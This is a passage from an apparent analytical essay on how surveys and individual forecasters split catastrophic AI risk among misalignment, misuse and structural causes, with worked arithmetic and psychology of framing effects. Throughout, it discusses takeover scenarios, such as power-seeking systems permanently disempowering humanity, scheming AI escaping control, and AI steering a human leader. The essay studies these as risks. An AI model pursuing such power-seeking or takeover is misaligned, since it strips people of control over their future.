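The experts' written reasons also suggest that they had trouble deciding which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share thought that the main non-AI dangers would remain substantial by themselves. Some of this is real disagreement about the future, but two people could also expect the same pandemic, in which AI speeds up some of the laboratory work, and disagree about whether to call it an AI catastrophe.

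### Smaller disasters may have different causes

LEAP comes closest to a breakdown by cause in its question about smaller events, those that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-enabled military systems. They less often named transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

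Infrastructure errors would often be honest mistakes, like the burnt-out transmission line in Shah and colleagues' example, and so may fit none of the three causes. The institute's summary does not list systems with unintended goals as a separate source, although they could cause some of the infrastructure errors. LEAP forecasters may still consider misalignment important for catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people. A faulty control system can easily kill 50 people but would need to fail in an extraordinary way to kill a tenth of humanity, whereas a system actively trying to stay out of human control might kill far more than 50.

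Answers to the same LEAP question make the Delphi probabilities look high. LEAP experts gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event from any AI-related cause by 2050, and a one in four chance that, if it happens by then, it happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 15 per cent chance by 2031. In the Delphi study, the average probabilities for several single risks were above 15 per cent by 2030, even though the threshold was a million deaths rather than 50.

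Some of the difference comes from the questions. The Delphi experts could count lasting damage to democracy or privacy, and they had to assume no new precautions. Specialists' pessimism may not explain the rest, because on LEAP's smaller events the superforecasters, with a median of 70 per cent, were more worried than the experts. The general public's median was 35 per cent.

The two panels' figures are much further apart for deaths on the largest scale. LEAP experts gave a 0.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is about one-seventieth of the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities, but it refers to more than 800 million deaths. Someone could fairly quote either figure as what "the experts" think about catastrophic AI risk, but each would give a very different impression.

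The institute now also publishes forecasts by AI models. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was a 12.3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 19 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause, which makes AI's share about 65 per cent. The models also forecast harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. These separate forecasts are more useful for comparing causes than a single total, but a misaligned system that launches a cyberattack seems to belong in two categories. The forecasts are not expert opinions, although the institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026.

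### A survey that asked for a division

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked for something much closer to assigned shares. It went to 135 researchers in August 2020, mostly at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". Because the question takes the catastrophe for granted, someone who thinks it very unlikely can give the same shares as someone who thinks it almost certain. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, by contrast, asked about the probability of catastrophe itself.

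Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI. In one, a single system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that causes an existential catastrophe only because of AI.

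Clarke and colleagues gave partial rules for classifying cases that fit more than one scenario. They counted misuse in a war that AI had made possible as war, and they excluded from the easy-to-measure scenario any case in which either of the other misalignment scenarios also happened. They still listed overlap between the scenarios as one of the survey's limitations.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other scenarios". The medians add up to less than 100 per cent because each was calculated separately. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for each named scenario and 25 per cent for "other scenarios".

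The most useful result for a three-way split is that the median respondent put a total of 50 per cent on the three misalignment scenarios. This figure also depends on how the scenarios are classified. The easy-to-measure scenario resembles the gradual loss of influence that some people classify as structural, and counting it as structural would bring misalignment below half for many respondents. War is just as hard to classify. It could be structural, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of a nuclear crisis, or misuse, since people would be deliberately using weapons that may be AI-enabled.

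The risk can't be fully divided among the three causes because respondents assigned a large share to "other scenarios". Some described what they had in mind, but most of those scenarios had no public write-up, and they could have involved any of the three causes. The survey also defined catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included a future in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently short of their potential. Clarke and colleagues also meant to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented, but they acknowledged that respondents may not have understood this.

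Respondents also disagreed a great deal, even though the medians were similar. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Yet 89 per cent of respondents gave a probability of 10 per cent or less to at least two scenarios, and 64 per cent did so for at least three. Most respondents therefore thought some scenarios more likely than others, but they disagreed about which. For the scenario with a single dominant system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 per cent.

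Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement by how far the typical answer was from the average, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each completely certain of a different option. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

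Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the findings cautiously and said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. The findings may also be dated, because the researchers surveyed answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Their views were already changing, and about 69 per cent said they had lowered their probability for the single dominant system since they first worked in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that some of them may have found that scenario as plausible as before but had come to expect a different catastrophe to happen first.

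## How individual forecasters break down their own estimates

Most well-known individual estimates of AI risk are totals with no breakdown. A round-up from September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists about 20 per cent for Elon Musk and 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and divides neither by cause. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amodei said his figure combines the risk of something going wrong with the model itself and the risk of something going wrong with people, organisations or countries. It therefore probably includes misalignment, misuse and structural causes. The same paper lists his figure among estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. It notes that the figure includes intentional misuse, but a reader skimming the list could easily mistake it for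 an estimate of misalignment alone.

A few forecasters explain how they calculate their estimates. Some add the probabilities of separate outcomes, and others multiply the probabilities of the steps leading to a single outcome.

### Adding outcomes and multiplying steps

The probabilities of different outcomes can be added only if no two of them can both happen, which is why those of the 24 risks in the Delphi study can't be. Forecasters can remove an overlap by redefining one of the outcomes. For instance, an AI takeover might kill most people, so they can add the probability of a takeover to the probability of mass death without one.

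Multiplying works along one pathway. If C is a catastrophe involving AI and E is human extinction, then

P(E and C) = P(C) × P(E given C).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this rule doesn't require C and E to be independent. The second probability assumes C has happened, so it already accounts for any connection between them. But the forecaster must actually imagine that C has happened before judging how likely E is.

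The product covers only one pathway to E. To get the total probability of E, the forecaster has to add the probability that E happens without C, and can leave this out only by assuming it is zero. The paper also warns that the causes of two branches may interact even though the branches never overlap and their probabilities can be added. For instance, a race between developers could make both a takeover and a terrorist attack more likely.

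### Christiano's 46 per cent

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the clearest example of adding risks together in a set of guesses he published in 2023. He estimated a 46 per cent chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The estimate isn't tied to a calendar date, and it assumes that people will try to prevent a takeover.

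| Outcome | Probability (per cent) | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15 | Mostly misalignment |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter ones they build do | 7 | Mostly misalignment |
| Most people die without an AI takeover | 9 | Misuse or structural |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15 | Misuse or structural |
| **Total** | **46** | |

Christiano did not sort his outcomes by cause, so the last column is an interpretation. He also gave a 20 per cent chance that most people die in the same ten years. The table omits this figure because it overlaps with the first three rows. It is the sum of 11 per cent for deaths in an AI takeover, which the first two rows already include, and the 9 per cent in the third row.

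If every takeover counts as misalignment, misalignment makes up 22 of the 46 points, or about 48 per cent, which is close to the median of 50 per cent in the survey by Clarke and colleagues. Christiano's figures don't determine the misuse share, which could be anywhere from almost nothing to just over half. His examples for the third row are more destructive war and terrorism. Terrorism is misuse, but a war might be either misuse or structural. In the last row he mentions people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. A dictator might create the dystopia on purpose, but the other two need no malice.

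Christiano divided the risk largely by outcome rather than by cause. People had asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and he thought they often confused extinction with a bad future, or an AI takeover with other ways for things to go wrong. His breakdown addresses both confusions, but it wasn't meant to compare the danger from terrorists with the danger from arms races.

The 46 per cent may also include some risk that shouldn't count as AI risk. Christiano described the final 15 per cent as mistakes during a period of accelerated technological change. AI would cause the acceleration but might not be directly involved in the mistakes. One commenter noted that, in Christiano's view, most of the 46 per cent wasn't "from AI". Counting only harm that AI causes directly would lower the total and raise takeover's share of it.

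Christiano put little weight on his numbers. He said readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build was really related to his day job. He didn't recommend deferring to that figure, and "definitely" not to the others, which he had only thought about in passing.

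This matters more for the shares than for the 15 per cent itself. The other three rows add up to 31 points, two-thirds of the total. If they were half as large, takeover by human-built systems would go from about a third of the risk to about half, even if the 15 per cent estimate stayed the same. So even when a specialist has considered misalignment carefully, the share calculated from that estimate can depend mostly on guesses about the other risks.

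One commenter replied with takeover probabilities similar to Christiano's, but was more sceptical of existential catastrophes without a takeover because they thought the world "really robust" and hard to derail. Takeover would therefore make up a much larger share of their total risk than of Christiano's. They also suspected that the similar numbers mainly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are on this subject.

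Other forecasters divide their totals only by severity and date. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12 per cent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more, so extinction within a few decades makes up at least three-quarters of his total. The comparable fraction for Christiano is below 44 per cent, because he assigns only 20 of his 46 percentage points to outcomes in which most people die. They expect different kinds of doom, but Buterin's two numbers don't show what he thinks would cause it.

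### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of one pathway to catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power over people would help them. In the catastrophe he describes, these systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

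| Step, by 2070 | Probability (per cent) | Product so far (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65 | 65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 52 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40 | 21 |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 14 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40 | 5.4 |
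| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 |

Carlsmith rounded his total estimate to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new numbers for the steps.

Readers can use the chain to find where they disagree. Someone who is sure that such systems will be possible can replace the first 65 per cent with 100, which raises the product to about 8 per cent. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy can lower the third number. But the 5 per cent can't meaningfully be divided among the steps, with one share for incentives and another for technical difficulty, because halving any one of the six numbers halves the total.

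Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate covers only power-seeking by misaligned systems. He explicitly excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people and misalignment that causes catastrophe without power-seeking. His estimate is therefore not comparable with Christiano's 46 per cent. Christiano's 15 per cent for takeover by human-built systems is closer in scope, although the dates and conditions differ.

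A commenter on an earlier version, posted as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, warned that such narrow definitions can move some risks out of "existential risk from misaligned AI" and into AI risk in general. This lowers the estimate and may give readers a false sense of security, so the commenter thought it would help to give a broader estimate as well. An answer to the forum question *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* gives both a single-digit percentage chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone, and a higher chance of human extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

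The same commenter on Carlsmith's draft gave a good reason for forecasters to report each risk's share of the total. Some people are generally more optimistic than others, which makes their absolute estimates hard to compare. These differences in optimism have less effect on their estimates of the risks' relative sizes.

Although Carlsmith's pathway is about misalignment, structural causes affect several of its steps. He thinks competition may lead developers to deploy systems they know might be misaligned, which makes the third step more likely. For the fourth, he expects the less responsible developers to go first and pressure others to follow or be left behind. He is also pessimistic about international coordination. His estimate would be lower for a world without a race, but he doesn't estimate how much lower. A forecaster who listed his 5 per cent under "misalignment" and then added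 a separate line for races could count the same futures twice.

### Whether long chains give low answers

Multiplying many steps tends to produce small numbers, and critics have asked whether this reflects the risk or the method. Carlsmith discusses three possible biases. People may fail to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so that every extra step lowers the result. Finally, the conclusion can be true even if one of the steps is false. For example, even without a strong incentive to build a dangerous system, someone might build one out of scientific curiosity.

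Because of the last problem, Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two. To check for the others, he rewrote the argument with three steps instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also points out that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

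His uncertainty about the inputs matters more than the number of steps. Using low estimates for every step gave a result of about 1 per cent, and using high estimates gave about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

The 2.6 per cent for misaligned AI in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is also the product of a chain of probabilities. The reviewer gives a 90 per cent chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30 per cent chance that better methods then fail too. The last two estimates are a 40 per cent chance that humanity doesn't shut AI down after some near misses and an 80 per cent chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone. Such products shrink quickly. In the review's example, five stages each have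 a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, but the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

The reviewer's other figure, about 8 per cent for catastrophes from other uses of AI, is a single direct guess, whereas the 2.6 per cent for misalignment is a product of five numbers. Together they come to 10.6 per cent, of which misalignment makes up about a quarter. If long chains of estimates do bias the result downwards, that share is too low simply because the reviewer thought about misalignment in more detail. Anyone comparing causes should probably estimate them all by the same method.

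### People who worry more about human power

The review is one of the few published breakdowns in which misaligned AI is clearly the smaller part. It doesn't divide the 8 per cent, so it is unclear how much of that risk comes from humans seizing power. The reviewer quotes and agrees with the philosopher Will MacAskill, who calls the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high and gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example. MacAskill lists human coups and concentration of power among the other existential challenges but gives no number for them.

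nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, does give numbers. This pseudonymous writer puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent. Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. The likeliest routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting on their own account for only about 8 per cent, mainly because their government could notice the company's growing power and step in. The estimates are partly gut feeling and partly the output of a simple model that itself runs on gut feelings, and the ranges are wide.

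The 23 per cent is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AI systems reliably doing what the people controlling them intend. It has to be multiplied by the probability of those conditions before it can be compared with the risk of AI takeover. The reviewer's figures for building and aligning superintelligence imply about an 82 per cent chance that both conditions hold, which would reduce the 23 per cent to about 19. That is seven times the 2.6 per cent for misaligned AI and more than double the reviewer's 8 per cent for everything else, so the two writers seem to disagree about human power, or about whether rule by a few people counts as permanent disempowerment. A pessimist about alignment would get a much smaller number from the same 23 per cent. Optimism about alignment increases the share of risk from human power seizure because it makes AI takeover less likely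 and makes it more likely that somebody has an obedient superintelligence to seize power with.

Assuming that alignment is solved separates human takeover from AI takeover, but it leaves out mixed cases. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter imagines a human leader who has seized power and thinks they are in charge, when the AI systems are almost guaranteed to end up in control and are using the leader for convenience. The commenter asks whether this is a human takeover or an AI takeover. A forecaster who adds the two probabilities needs to decide which it is, or the case will be counted twice or not at all.

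Some forecasters group human power grabs with structural causes. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI, one participant gave a combined chance of about 40 per cent for a group of outcomes that included gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. They put the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI systems at about 10 per cent, after allowing for efforts to control them. In another discussion, a commenter who put the total risk at 20 to 30 per cent expected most of it to come from complex systems of many AIs and an economy that no longer depends on people. They thought developers would align individual systems well enough to prevent any one of them from taking over. Both considered structural causes much more likely than a direct AI takeover, but neither gave a separate number for a coup.

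A forecaster can also worry more about human takeover than AI takeover without thinking it more likely. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems will probably have better values, by human standards, than an average person, though AI values are much less certain than human ones. A takeover would itself be evidence that the human or AI responsible has worse values than expected. This argument is about how much harm a takeover would do, so it doesn't change the share of the probability assigned to either kind.

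### A probability tree for any worldview

A tree can combine adding and multiplying. Participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a programme for collaborative research projects, built one for people who disagree about almost everything. As Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explains, users choose a catastrophe and a time frame and then enter their own probabilities. Each branching divides the possible worlds in two. For a catastrophe E and a type of world A, the calculation is

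P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A).

The tree has four branchings:

1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely, or not?
2. If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI system or from several?
3. If from a single system, does the system have an internal model of the danger it is causing? A simple missile detector that a nuclear power has trusted with retaliation would not.
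4. If it has such a model, does it expect the catastrophe to happen? A hostile superintelligence would, while a well-meaning system that has made a mistake would not.

The last branching led the team to consider it much more likely that powerful and otherwise aligned systems would make mistakes, a possibility they had not thought much about before. Herrington gives the example of a chimpanzee, who might suppose that creatures clever enough to reach the moon would never be stupid enough to cause climate change.

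None of the branchings separates misalignment, misuse and structural causes. The project's members put an AI that hands dangerous weapons to a rogue nation under the single-system branch, alongside an AI that takes over by itself. The branch for several systems includes both AIs conspiring against humanity and countries becoming paranoid about one another's AIs. Even the first branching doesn't quite isolate AI risk. It divides worlds by whether AI raises the danger overall, so the AI side can include catastrophes that would have happened anyway. Herrington says the group debated this definition and found it hard to make precise.

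The site's sensitivity analysis measures which inputs matter most. It calculates the derivative of the total with respect to each input, which is how much the total changes per small change in that input. Raising the chance of catastrophe in one branch raises the total in proportion to how likely that branch is. Moving probability from one branch to its neighbour changes the total only if the user thinks one is more dangerous than the other.

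A branch's position in the tree affects its weight. When the reset button sets every value to 50 per cent, the worlds in which AI doesn't add to the danger have a weight of one half, and those with several dangerous systems have a quarter. A single system that knowingly brings about the catastrophe, the classic misalignment story, is at the bottom of the tree and has only a sixteenth. Users can change these values, but anyone who adjusts only a few will keep some weights that come from the tree's layout.

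The site compares two people's estimates using what it calls crux analysis, which takes one number at a time and calculates how far each person's total would move if they adopted the other's answer. In Herrington's example, person A gives a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if the danger comes from several AIs, and person B gives 15. Adopting B's answer would raise A's total by 2.2 percentage points, and adopting A's would lower B's by 2.4. The effects differ because A gives that scenario a probability of about 44 per cent and B about 48. Agreeing on one number can widen the gap between the two totals if it is the only number on which the more pessimistic person was more hopeful.

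Users can also enter ranges. One mode calculates the highest and lowest totals that the ranges allow, much as Carlsmith did to get 1 to 40 per cent. The other, which Herrington generally recommends, draws many random values from each range as if the inputs were independent. Carlsmith tried something similar and got a narrower range, but he warned that it misses some correlations between steps. Someone whose general optimism skews their estimate for one branch has probably skewed the others in the same direction.

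An AI model generated the preset worldviews for prominent figures from public statements. The people have not endorsed them, so the presets are not evidence of what those people think.

Several commenters objected that the tree leaves out what drives their estimates. One thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of existential catastrophe, and said the tree lacked questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment methods will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another said their estimate depended mostly on whether countries agree to a strong enough ban and on how hard alignment is. The project replied that "AI" includes simple systems as well as superintelligence, and that a structure meant for everyone will have parts that some people find meaningless and others find essential.

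The objection is serious, even though the tree's arithmetic is valid for any set of branches. A treaty could lower the risk in several branches at once, so two people who disagree only about the treaty would enter different numbers in many places. Because the crux analysis changes one number at a time, it would show them several small disagreements instead of one large one.

Borretti's *Possible Futures* (2026) maps the future with branches closer to what these commenters wanted. It divides outcomes by whether people build superintelligence, whether they align it and to whom, how deadly an unaligned one would be, and how many there are. An international agreement to stop has its own branch. The map has no probabilities, and anyone who added them would have trouble finding the total for misuse, because "Misuse Doom" splits off before superintelligence arrives, and the futures in which someone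 rules the world with an obedient superintelligence appear elsewhere on the map. "Misuse Doom" also includes a case in which a legitimate government laboratory accidentally starts a pandemic after AI has sped up its research.

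## How the wording of the question changes the shares

The layout of a question can change the shares even when forecasters choose every number themselves. Psychologists have found that people give too little probability to causes that a list leaves out, give a cause more when the question spells out its parts, and lean towards dividing probability equally among the options they see. The experiments were about things like car trouble and the weather, so applying the findings to AI risk takes some guesswork.

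### Causes left off the list

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students divided 100 starting failures among the seven.

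On average they gave 7.8 failures to "other" and 39 to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so it should have given "other" about 46.8, but it gave 14. Most of the missing probability went to the branches still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and it gave "other" 22.7 when it should have given 61.1.

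Professional mechanics made the same mistake. With the first three branches missing, they gave "other" 21.5 per cent when it should have received 44.1. Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing probability to "other" and students who saw the same tree moved only 16 per cent. But there were only 29 mechanics in all, and they still gave more than half of the missing probability to the branches that remained.

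In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also gave the car a lower overall chance of failing. A list of AI risks that omits an important cause might therefore lower a forecaster's estimate of total risk as well as distort the shares.

Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?* (1994) tested three explanations for the effect: people may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew up the list to have included everything important. Trusting the list is not always a mistake. Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios in their 2020 survey because these were the most prominent in earlier discussions of AI risk, so a respondent could reasonably take the list as a sign of what other researchers considered likely.

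Survey respondents gave "other scenarios" a median of 20 per cent, the highest of the six options. The fault-tree results suggest that even this could be too low. A question that offers only misalignment, misuse and structural causes is more likely to distort the shares, because it has no "other" option.

### Breaking a cause into parts

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Tversky and Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In one experiment, people judged that 58 per cent of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Others, who judged natural causes separately, gave 22 per cent to heart attacks, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, a total of 73 per cent.

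Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the theory as a formula. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is how strong the evidence for a description seems. A broad description such as "anything else" usually gets less support than its parts would get separately. Suppose four options each have a support of 1, and people count only half the support for the three options hidden inside "anything else". Each option then gets 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 per cent, and the four add up to 160.

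Koehler and colleagues told 115 people that a student was majoring in exactly one of four social sciences and asked for the probability of each. All but seven gave probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent. The totals were higher when the student had taken a course that fitted all four subjects, such as statistics. Evidence that AI will soon be very powerful similarly makes nearly every route to catastrophe look more plausible, so an expert who rates the routes one at a time might raise all their probabilities by too much.

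Requiring the shares to add up to 100 per cent doesn't stop the wording of the question from changing them. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors the same short description of a young woman with abdominal pain and told them that she had only one condition, so their probabilities should total 100 per cent. Half the doctors saw two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 per cent. The average for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one.

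The wording can also affect what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues asked medical students whether to order a brain scan for a patient with fever and headache. Twenty per cent recommended the scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, compared with 32 per cent when it listed four more.

Naming parts of a category can lower the probability people give to the whole if those parts are untypical, as Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*. They asked, for instance, how likely a cheerful eight-year-old was to hate some kinds of pet. Across all their questions, people gave an average of 56 per cent when the question named no examples and 57 when it named a typical one, such as tarantulas. The average fell to 45 when the question named an untypical one, such as horses, even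 though "or some other types of pets" still covered everything else. So a survey that illustrates misalignment with a story its respondents find far-fetched may get a lower estimate than one with no story.

### The pull towards equal shares

The third effect is called partition dependence. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, and so a starting guess of one half. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities and a starting guess of one seventh. Across this and two similar questions, 49 per cent of people who saw the second kind of wording gave the equal-shares answer it suggested, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw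 the first kind.

People did this even when they had relevant information. In another experiment, they read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and judged her chance of an offer. The median estimate was 40 per cent with the yes-or-no wording and 23 per cent with wording that drew attention to the other applicants.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that the same thing happens when an analyst asks people for the probability of each event in a list of mutually exclusive events. They think people typically start from equal shares and then adjust too little.

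Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. The median answer to the weather question was 24 per cent with one wording and 15 per cent with the other, and the medians for the job question were 70 and 50 per cent. They found no reliable difference for a question about share prices or for a choice between a sure $10 and a $50 bet on a share. In the original betting experiment, 23 per cent took the bet with one wording and 11 per cent with the other, but in the replication the figures were 21 and 24 per cent.

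Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication, while FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as mixed in its entry on *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*. Both seem fair. The effect on stated probabilities is probably real but smaller than it first appeared, and it may not carry over to decisions.

Asking for ranges instead of single numbers doesn't remove the effect, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. Knowledge of the subject seems to help more. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models how people form judgments from a few mental samples, predicts a stronger effect where people know less, and cites experiments that found this. Forecasts of AI catastrophe may therefore be especially vulnerable, because even specialists have little to go on.

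Another approach is to estimate the pull and subtract it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgment as a mixture of a person's actual evidence and a prior belief in equal chances. In a simple version, with n options,

stated share = (1 − k) × considered share + k/n,

where k is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. Anyone who knew k could work backwards to the considered share. For AI risk k is unknown, and it probably differs from person to person.

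### What the options do to misalignment's share

The formula at least shows whether a list of options raises or lowers misalignment's share. This table gives that share for a forecaster who divides the probability equally among the options.

| Options offered | Misalignment's share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Misalignment, or anything else | 50 |
| Misalignment, misuse, structural causes | 33 |
| Misalignment, misuse, structural causes, other | 25 |
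| Three misalignment scenarios, misuse, war, other | 50 |

The last row is the list that Clarke and colleagues used. Suppose someone would give misalignment 60 per cent after careful thought, and the pull is half-strength (k = 0.5). This person would answer 55 per cent with the list in the last row and 42.5 per cent with the list in the third row.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein similarly found in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Clarke and colleagues split misalignment into three scenarios, but their single misuse scenario covered both terrorists with new weapons and dictators who use AI to stay in power. A list with one misalignment scenario and three misuse scenarios would probably have produced a lower share for misalignment, although nobody knows how much lower.

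The averages in that survey look very much like partition dependence. Six equal shares would be 16.7 per cent each, and the mean for every named scenario was between 15 and 18 per cent. The medians were also nearly equal. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treated the near-tie as the respondents' real view and expressed surprise that misuse and war had not ranked above more speculative scenarios.

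But the individual answers were far from equal. About half the respondents gave 5 per cent or less to at least two of the options, which no one splitting the probability evenly six ways would do. According to the post, people who worked on policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and people in technical work about systems that pursue the wrong goals. These differences may have roughly cancelled out in the averages. The list could still have pulled answers weakly towards equal shares, for example if someone who thought a scenario had a 1 per cent chance wrote down 5. The survey can't separate these explanations, because everyone saw the same list.

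Partition dependence may also have affected the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which offered five levels of harm for each risk. Equal shares would put 20 per cent on the top level, catastrophe, and the five highest averages for that level were all within four points of 20. The effect might partly explain why the figures look so high compared with other forecasts. It would also make the risks look more alike than the experts thought they were, by moving every answer towards the same number. It can't fully explain the answers, because the averages for several risks fell when the experts assumed new precautions, although the five levels stayed the same.

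### Combining different people's answers

A group's shares depend on how the researchers combine individual answers, as well as on the wording of the question. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median was 10 to 12.5 per cent for each of five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other", so the medians add up to between 70 and 82.5 per cent. The medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to at most 37.5 per cent, but the median of respondents' totals for those three scenarios was 50 per cent.

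Neither result is an error. Three invented forecasters are enough to produce both.

| Forecaster | Sudden AI takeover | Gradual AI takeover | Misuse | Both takeovers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| **Median** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| **Mean** | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Each forecaster's shares for the three scenarios add up to 100, but the medians add up to only 30. A median ignores how far the highest answer is from the middle one, and here every scenario has one strong believer whose 80 per cent drops out. A and B both expect an AI takeover and disagree only about its speed, so the median for the two takeovers together is 90 even though the separate medians add up to 20. (Medians can also add up to more than 100. If three people each split the probability evenly between a different two of three options,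 every median is 50.)

With only two categories, misalignment and "not misalignment", the medians always add up to 100. The 50 per cent in the survey is therefore a sound answer to the narrower question of how the typical respondent divided the risk between the three misalignment scenarios and everything else.

Researchers can rescale the medians to add up to 100 by dividing each one by their total. For the survey, this puts the three misalignment scenarios at between 40 and 48 per cent, depending on the exact medians. However, the result no longer describes the typical respondent, whose total for misalignment was 50.

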